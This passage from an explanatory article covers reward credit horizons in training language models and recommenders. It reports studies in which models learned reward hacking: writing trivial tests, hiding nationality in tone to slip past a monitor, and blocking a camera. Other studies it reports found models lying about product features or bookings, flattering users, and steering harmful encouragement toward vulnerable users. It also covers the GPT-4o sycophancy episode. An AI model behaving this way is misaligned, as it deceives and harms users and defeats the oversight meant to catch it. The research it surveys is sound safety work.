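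How often rewards arrive does not determine how far back the trainer credits them. An engineer could score a programming agent after every command and still credit each command with the sum of all later scores. The agent would get more frequent information without a shorter credit horizon.

| What the engineer rewards | Later consequences that count | Consequences that don't count |
|---|---|---|
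| A whole attempt, scored at the end | Every effect on the final score | Effects the score doesn't measure |
| Each step, credited with all later step scores | Every effect on later scores in the attempt | Effects the scores don't measure |
| Each step, credited with its own score only | Only those the grader predicts | Actual effects on later steps |
| A single reply, rated at once | Only those the rater predicts | The rest of the conversation, and what the user does with the reply |

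None of these methods can credit a consequence that appears after the attempt or conversation ends, unless the score includes a measurement or prediction of it. For example, if a program passes its tests today but proves hard to maintain next year, training on the test results does not account for that difficulty.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

A common method for whole-attempt rewards is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at one task, and the trainer compares each attempt with the others. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, its *advantage* is

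Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes four programs and the trainer runs ten tests on each. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, while a partial-credit reward is the fraction of tests the program passes.

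| Tests passed by the four programs | Advantages, all-or-nothing | Advantages, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 5, 3 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1.57, 0, −0.39, −1.18 |
| 6, 6, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.82, 0.82, 0, −1.63 |

In the second group, no program passes all ten tests, so the model learns nothing from the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit pushes the model towards the programs that passed six tests, which helps if they are nearly right but hurts if their approach can never pass all ten.

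Every part of an attempt receives the same advantage. If a careless command causes a failure forty commands later, the failure counts in full against that command, but also against the harmless commands in between. The credit horizon therefore covers the whole attempt, but the credit is noisy.

Subtracting a group's average reward can hide effects that carry over from one attempt to the next. In the invented task, option 1 pays 0.1 more than option 2 immediately but lowers the next reward by 0.6. Suppose each choice is a complete attempt, and all four attempts in a group start from the same past choice. If two attempts pick each option, option 1 has an advantage of +1 and option 2 has an advantage of −1, whatever the past choice was. If the past choice was option 1, all four rewards are 0.6 lower, so subtracting their average removes the loss. The learner ends up always choosing option 1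 and earning 0.3 per choice, instead of the 0.8 it would earn by always choosing option 2.

Such a learner does not necessarily stop at exactly equal local rates, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups whose rewards vary little. Suppose a learner without state faces Sakai and Fukai's task in very large groups, and one randomly picked choice from each group becomes the past choice for the next group. It would settle near p = 0.65, where the local rates are about 0.35 and 0.27 and its average reward is about 0.32. Without the division, it would settle at the matching point, p = 0.75. With the division, it ignores the internality but does not match exactly, like the learner with an entropy bonus.

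All this requires effects that outlast an attempt. Many training environments start each attempt afresh, which rules them out.

### CANOPY and policy drift

Pu, Li and colleagues ask in *Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) why training on all-or-nothing rewards often stalls on long tasks. They blame two faults in how engineers usually run this training, and propose a recipe called CANOPY to correct them.

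One fault is too few attempts per task. A group is *informative* only if it contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, a group of n attempts is informative with probability

1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, 34% of groups of 8 attempts are informative, meaning that they contain both a success and a failure, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Small groups also give a more erratic signal. A single success among n attempts has an advantage of √(n − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of 8, while each failure has an advantage of −0.38. At a 5% success rate, 83% of informative groups of 8 contain just one success, compared with 40% of informative groups of 32.

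Pu and colleagues call the other fault *policy drift*. They define it as the tendency of the distribution from which the model actually samples its attempts to move away from the distribution that the training update assumes. They trace it to four causes:

1. Nothing anchors the model to its starting behaviour. Repeated training on the same tasks reinforces what already works, and the variety of attempts falls.
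2. The trainer reuses one batch of attempts for several updates, so the later updates learn from an older version of the model.
3. The trainer averages within each attempt before averaging across attempts. Each part of a long attempt then counts for less, and the model shifts towards short ones.
4. Partial-credit or step scores differ from real success, and the model moves towards the scores.

CANOPY rewards only complete success and gives equal weight to every token the model writes. It uses 32 attempts per task and one update per batch, and it penalises the model for departing from its original version.

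The main test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on 90 tasks for 90 updates, using 259,200 attempts. Its average success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. With more turns and a longer context at test time, it reached 83.2%, and a single run submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9%. On harder test tasks, some of which involved apps absent from training, the leaderboard run scored 67.6%. Two systems built around larger closed models have scored higher on the standard tasks, one of them under easier rules.

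The researchers then retrained the model, changing one part of the recipe at a time. The table shows success rates on the standard test tasks and the model's final *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs.

| Version | Success rate | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5% | 0.217 |
| Partial-credit reward | 77.7% | 0.194 |
| Averaging within attempts first | 74.1% | 0.140 |
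| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% | 0.093 |
| No anchor to the original model | 72.5% | 0.038 |
| 8 attempts per task | 63.1% | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | 0.036 |

They trained each version only once, and they treat the 1.8-point gap between partial credit and all-or-nothing reward as suggestive. The larger gaps are clear but have more than one possible cause. The version with eight attempts per task was trained on a quarter as many attempts in total, and the version with two updates per batch also had twice as many updates, each from half as much data.

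Policy drift in this sense means that the policy narrows and follows a proxy, which is different from melioration. Pu and colleagues recorded entropy and success rates, and none of their measurements shows a model equalising local reward rates. AppWorld has no internality between attempts because their system isolates each attempt from the others. Within an attempt, training credits every effect on the final score. Rewards did become nearly equal late in training, when the average reward on the training tasks passed 0.99, but this happened because almost every attempt succeeded, not because the model had settled on a poor allocation.

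### When finer-grained rewards help

The partial-credit result is weak evidence about step-level rewards. Partial credit still arrives once, at the end, and applies to the whole attempt, so both versions had the same credit horizon. The comparison also used 32 attempts per task. With that many attempts, all-or-nothing rewards already give plenty of informative groups, so partial credit has the least to add. Pu and colleagues didn't run the comparison with eight attempts per task.

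Theory gives a clearer case for more frequent feedback. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments and let the learner receive one signal per segment. They measure *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. If the signal is a thumbs up or down, their bound on regret contains the factor

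exp(H r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With H r_max = 8, the factor is about 55 for one signal per episode and 2.7 for four. Raters of a long stretch with a very high or very low total almost always give the same answer, so the learner can't tell a good action from a bad one. Shorter stretches get more varied answers. If the signal is instead the sum of the rewards in the segment, dividing the episode further hardly helps.

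Du and colleagues study small, fully specified problems, so their numbers don't apply to language models. Their learner uses the feedback to estimate the reward of each action, then plans for the whole episode. The result supports giving feedback more often, but it doesn't support crediting each action only with its own feedback.

Step-level rewards are attractive for training language models because they might reduce the number of attempts needed. CANOPY's main run took about 2,690 GPU hours to master 90 training tasks. GVPO, a rival method that adds signals from the course of each attempt, scored 72.6% on AppWorld with groups of at most eight attempts, while CANOPY scored 63.1% with groups of eight. But GVPO used a base model more than twice as large, so a fair comparison would train the same model with each method, using the same number of attempts.

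### Rating advice before its results are known

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's replies, and training makes the preferred replies more likely. A rater who judges advice before anyone acts on it has to predict its results, and the advice can distort that prediction.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The assistant knew the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. *True utility* was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

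A larger language model played the customers and raters during training. It rated the assistant either straight after the conversation (immediate feedback) or after being shown whether the product met the requirement (hindsight feedback). Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, who picked questions from a short menu and read prepared answers.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
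|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: rating (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. The same pattern appeared in simulations with Llama-2-7B and in the human results with Llama-3-8B, which used different training algorithms.

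Hindsight feedback also has a limited horizon. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees outcomes for N steps, the unseen later outcomes can change a comparison between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹ × (range of rewards)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between zero and one, this limit is 3.1 for ten steps and 0.05 for fifty.

The reward in this experiment left out an important consequence, but there was no internality, because deceived customers never came back during training and so lying didn't lower the assistant's own later ratings. The assistant got nearly the highest possible rating, but the rating was a bad measure of what customers wanted. If the same customers had returned and given lower ratings after a bad purchase, lying would have caused the kind of loss that a meliorating learner overlooks.

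### Crediting a reply with the rest of the conversation

Ratings of single replies also miss effects on later turns. A clarifying question may look less helpful than a direct answer, even if it saves the user three corrections. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards each reply for how well the conversation goes afterwards.

For each candidate reply, the method simulates several continuations, with another language model playing the user, and averages the scores of the resulting conversations. Each score combines success at the user's task with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The simulation runs for only a few turns to save computation.

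They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way for document editing, programming and mathematics. The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, and one of the trained versions. The editing score measures overlap with a target article.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing score | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
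| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in editing (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The gains in task success were modest, and prompting alone accounted for part of them. Interactivity doubled, but the training reward had included a similar rating. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, people were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model and spent 10.4% less time.

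Wu and colleagues trained models for document editing and varied only the credit horizon. They applied the same score either to the conversation up to the current reply or to a continuation of one, two or three turns. Looking ahead improved the results, and looking further ahead generally helped more. This is evidence that credit for later turns matters. It doesn't show where the models trained on immediate scores would have settled, because Wu and colleagues recorded no reward rates for alternative kinds of reply.

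Consequences beyond the simulated turns still have no effect in this training method, even if frequent questions would make people stop using the assistant next month.

### Myopic training on purpose

A longer credit horizon also lets a model learn to set up later rewards in ways its designers don't want. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening the horizon to prevent hacks that need several steps.

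Training credits each action only with the reward for that step, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

MONA reward = immediate reward + approval

The overseer must predict the later effects without waiting to observe them. In the invented task, an overseer who knew that option 1 lowers the next reward by 0.6 could give it an approval of −0.6. Option 1 would then look 0.5 worse than option 2, and a myopic learner would correctly choose option 2. Any penalty above 0.1 would be enough, so the overseer's estimate can be quite rough. If the overseer missed the effect entirely, the learner would always choose option 1.

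Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, with the same rewards for both methods.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests. Each method had ten training runs.

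In the loan application experiment, the model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, summarising the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. MONA models reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the models' decisions.

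An agent on a grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it recorded the first box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but the MONA agent didn't block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

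The test-writing task contains an internality, because the tests the model writes now affect how easily it earns its next reward. The myopic model did not collect that later reward, as the theory predicts. Ignoring the internality produced better programs here because the extra reward came from cheating. The result isn't evidence of matching, though, because the model wrote tests once and code once rather than dividing repeated choices between options, and Farquhar and colleagues report no local reward rates.

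They also object to hindsight feedback because it puts actual or simulated outcomes back into the reward. To test this, they based approval in the loan task on how well a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model being trained again learned to signal nationality, even though it received no credit for its own later decision.

Whether hindsight feedback helps depends on how well the outcome measures success. A shopper can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution, and hindsight feedback made the shopping assistant more honest. In the loan task, the most accurate decisions used information that the designers had forbidden, so outcome-based feedback rewarded the violation.

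A model trained with MONA loses the reward from good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. They show that the model would lose no reward if approval equalled the true future value of each action under the best policy. If approval instead reflects the results an expert would get from that point on, the model does at least as well as the expert. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought engineers could still detect and correct.

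MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns the expected test answers. Engineers could also undo some of its effect by training several MONA models and keeping the one with the highest total reward, since this kind of selection led Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners to cooperate.

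## Systems that change their own users and data

The shoppers whom the assistant deceived never came back during training, but people who use a deployed system often do. Engineers retrain the system on their behaviour, which partly reflects what earlier versions showed them. If a news service fills its front page with celebrity gossip, some readers click on gossip more often and others leave. Both changes enter the data for the next version. This internality works through people and can last much longer than any conversation or task that a trainer scores.

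### Stable and optimal policies

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a prediction *performative* because it influences the outcome it predicts. Let L(θ, φ) be the average error of model θ on the data that appear while model φ is in use.

- A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data that θ produces. It has the lowest L(·, θ), so retraining on those data returns the same model.
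- A model θ is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower error on the data that the other model would itself produce. It has the lowest L(θ, θ).

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the ideas of stability and optimality to policies, which can change the rewards and how an environment responds to actions. A stable policy earns at least as much reward as any other policy could in the environment that the stable policy has produced. An optimal policy earns the most reward when each policy is judged in the environment it produces.

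They illustrate the difference with two actions, a and b. If a policy picks a with probability θ, then a yields a reward of 1/2 − εθ and b yields 1/2 + εθ. With ε = 0.2, the best policy picks action a 25% of the time and averages 0.525 per step. At that mix, b yields 0.55 and a yields 0.45, so a meliorating learner picks a less often. It stops adjusting when it always picks b, where either action would yield 0.5. That policy is performatively stable, and its average reward is about 5% lower than the best policy's.

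### An app that sends too many notifications

Retraining can push a system past its best setting. Suppose an app sends each user a notification on a share θ of days. Clicks add points and complaints subtract them. Users tire of frequent notifications, so each one earns 0.6 − θ points on average. After each version has run for a while, the engineers measure the average points per notification, assume it will stay the same, and add half of it to θ.

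| Version | Days with a notification | Points per notification | Points per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.25 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 47.5% | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 53.8% | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| Stable point | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Best point | 30% | 0.30 | 0.090 |

The second version is close to the best, and every later version earns less. Retraining stops at 60%, where sending a notification and not sending one both earn nothing. The app is then matching, because the two options have equal local reward rates.

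The engineers here use *repeated gradient descent*, which takes one step at a time towards whatever would have done better on the latest data. With *repeated risk minimisation*, they would switch straight to the best policy for those data. Since each notification earns 0.5 in version 1, they would send one every day. Each one would then lose 0.4, so they would stop until people had recovered, then start again. The app would keep switching between daily notifications and none.

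Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, give an abstract example with the same structure, in which the stable value is twice the optimal one. They split the slope of the performance measure into two parts. For the app, which earns θ(0.6 − θ) per day, the slope is

(0.6 − θ) + θ × (−1)

Sending one more notification affects total reward in two ways. It adds the value that the notification would have if people's reactions stayed the same, and it reduces the value of all the other notifications because people tire of them. Izzo and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent accounts for only the first effect.

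These parts correspond to the direct and indirect terms in Sakai and Fukai's proof, and retraining omits the same term as melioration. This comparison is an inference from the two derivations, and one search found no publication that makes it. The correspondence is limited because many retrained models don't divide choices between options. A credit model, for example, has no local reward rates to equalise, though it can still settle at a stable point that is worse than the optimum.

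Izzo and colleagues propose estimating the missing part by comparing successive versions. Between versions 1 and 2, θ rose by 0.25 and the points per notification fell by 0.25, so each notification loses one point for each unit increase in θ. At version 2 the full slope is 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10, so the engineers should send fewer notifications. A step of half that size takes them to exactly 30%. The engineers are learning from variation in their own behaviour, as a learner with an eligibility trace does. The estimate is reliable only if people have finished reacting to each version and nothing else has changed between versions. Izzo and colleagues also assume that the engineers know the general form of the data's distribution.

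Reinforcement learning researchers have since pursued the same goal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work as retraining repeatedly in search of a stable but suboptimal policy, and proposes a method for finding the optimal one. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive a policy gradient that includes the policy's effect on its environment. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that both methods are guaranteed to succeed only under extra mathematical conditions.

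### How much stability costs

A stable model can be almost as good as the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close together if the error rises steeply enough away from its minimum and the data respond smoothly to changes in the model. Their example is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ.

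| Model | Forecast | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's error is only about 2% higher, and its forecast is accurate. The optimal model's forecast is exaggerated because exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. If heads meant a loan default, the optimal model would make defaults more common among borrowers it already rated as risky.

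A system that influences people can therefore fail by neglecting that influence and losing reward, as the app does, or by exploiting it to gain reward, changing people in ways they or its designers would reject. A longer credit horizon helps with neglect but creates more opportunities for exploitation, which was also the concern behind MONA.

In other cases, stability does not guarantee low error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest possible error once we count the model's effect on the data.

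A better learning algorithm doesn't necessarily help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that every online algorithm with low *external regret* converges to performative stability. External regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and the loss of the best single model on the same data, so it ignores the different data that model would have produced. Once the app has settled at 60%, notifications earn nothing because its users are so tired of them. Any other value of θ would also earn nothing from users this tired, so the app has no external regret, even though it could earn 0.09 points a day by sending half as many notifications and letting users recover.

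Mandal's stability tests for reinforcement learning have the same gap, because they evaluate a rival policy in the environment that the deployed policy produced. A single policy passes the weaker test, *local stability*, if no small change to it would increase reward in that environment. Mandal proves that a suitable algorithm can bring a random mixture of policies close to local stability, however abruptly the environment reacts. The remaining distance from local stability falls as one over the square root of the number of deployments, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many deployments. The stronger test also covers large changes of policy, and in one constructed environment every mixture fails it by a fixed margin.

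### A simulated news service

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a small news service to test whether a training method can lead a recommender to change its users. The service had ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrived, and a small neural network predicted which type of article they would click. The service put one type at the top of the page, choosing it at random according to the network's predictions. The user clicked an article according to their own interests, and the network learned from that click.

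Krueger and colleagues programmed the top article to affect users in two ways. Seeing a type of article there raised that user type's interest in it, as repeated exposure to a false story makes people more likely to believe it. The user type also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much it liked the top article. If its interest in that article was 0.3 on each visit, a hundred visits would multiply its weight in the draw for the next visitor by about 2.5. The service could therefore become more accurate by learning what users liked, by changing what they liked, or by losing the users who were hard to predict.

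All the recommenders were supervised learners, trained only to predict the current click. In one condition, 20 of them learned separately, each in its own copy of the service. In the other, they went through population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, with matching random starting points in the two conditions.

Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of user left. Krueger and colleagues plot the amount of drift but give no numbers for it. The pattern held under other settings as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and the user base changed faster than individual interests.

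When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more drift above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive to change users.

The direction of causation is uncertain, though. Drift makes users easier to predict, so some recommenders may have passed 60% because their users had already changed. Testing each recommender on the original users as well would show how much of its accuracy came from better prediction.

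Context swapping kept most learners myopic in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it did not noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training. It mainly slowed learning in recommenders trained without selection. Krueger and colleagues suggest that once the user populations had diverged, a recommender that suited one population no longer suited the next.

Ordinary training also caused drift, because the researchers had programmed every recommendation to affect users. That training didn't reward the recommenders for influencing users, so their recommendations didn't take this influence into account. Selecting recommenders for accuracy increased the influence, which is consistent with them exploiting it. The designers wanted accurate predictions of existing users' interests, so the extra drift was a failure even though it came with a higher score. These measurements don't show whether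 the recommenders equalised reward rates.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Companies that run chatbots can collect ratings from users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens if some users give high ratings to harmful replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on conversations with simulated users. Another language model rated the replies. After each round, they made the highest-rated replies more likely and the lowest-rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

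| Task | What the model learned to do | When the reward came |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Encourage wishes such as drug use or violence | After the reply |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view | After the reply |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or discourage the user from booking | Within two turns |
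| Advice on a risky action | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user would try it | After the user had tried it and enjoyed it |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Similar training of Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also increased problematic behaviour.

In most of these tasks, the model exploits a flaw in the ratings and is rewarded almost immediately, so a completely myopic learner could learn the same behaviour. In the advice task, however, the model changes what a user does and then benefits from a better rating later in the conversation, which is the reverse of melioration. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up for this task is unrealistic.

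Like the shopping assistant's false claims, a lie about a booking could become a case of neglect after deployment, because travellers who discovered it might not return. Williams and colleagues note that travellers probably would discover it.

In another version of the therapy task, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It still did so when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

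Such targeting can raise average ratings. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's chance of giving a thumbs-up from 30% to 90% and lowers everyone else's from 90% to 30%. Encouraging everybody would reduce the average by 58 percentage points. Encouraging only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 1.2 points, so a company that watched only its average ratings would see a slight improvement.

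Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy task, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false claims but led the trained model to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no difference between a harmful model and the original.

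The researchers also tried optimising over as many as ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, but their results aren't enough to test this. The results also can't show how common vulnerable users are, because no real people took part.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery

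A similar reward signal contributed to a problem with real users in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and negative emotions, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

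The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

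OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this account, the sycophancy came from neglecting long-term effects. But ratings that favour agreeable replies would reward flattery even if no user ever came back, so the case may be closer to the therapy task than to the notification app.

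OpenAI's posts give no figures showing that flattery lowered the same users' later ratings, or that a less flattering model would have earned better ratings in total. Both would be needed to show that the model lost reward by neglecting its later effects. The full release lasted only about three days before the rollback began, which left little time for users' habits to change.

OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people eventually tire of flattery, but if flattery makes them more dependent on the assistant, a measure of long-term satisfaction might reward flattery even more. OpenAI named emotional reliance as a research concern that its release process did not yet cover.

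### Why usage data can't identify the better allocation

Suppose an outside researcher sees from the notification app's log that it sends notifications on 45% of days and that each one earns 0.15 points. If people tire as described above, the app should cut back to 30%. But if every notification earned 0.15 points however many the app sent, it should send one every day. The researcher can't tell from the log which case is true, because it covers only one sending rate. At the stable point, the log would look the same as one from an app whose notifications had never interested anyone.

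A short experiment can make the mistake worse. Suppose the engineers start by sending notifications on 30% of days, the best rate, and then raise the rate to 60% for a test group. Before people's habits change, each notification still earns 0.3 points, so the test group yields 0.18 points a day and everybody else yields 0.09. The change seems to double the reward, but the test group will yield nothing once its members tire of notifications. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models this kind of delay, in which users of a recommender or chatbot adapt gradually to a new policy.

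Records of many past versions contain more variation, but other things also change between versions. If ratings fall after an update, the cause may be the update, a competitor's new product or the arrival of less enthusiastic users. A better experiment would randomly assign separate groups of users to different allocations and keep each group on its allocation until its behaviour settled. The groups should have little contact with each other, and the researchers should keep counting people who leave. Otherwise, an allocation that drives away dissatisfied users could appear to satisfy everyone.

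Even that experiment would only find the allocation with the highest measured reward. If the reward is clicks or thumbs-up ratings, that allocation may be the one that changes people most. Researchers would also need to measure outcomes for users that the system's training doesn't reward, such as whether they followed harmful advice or later regretted a purchase.
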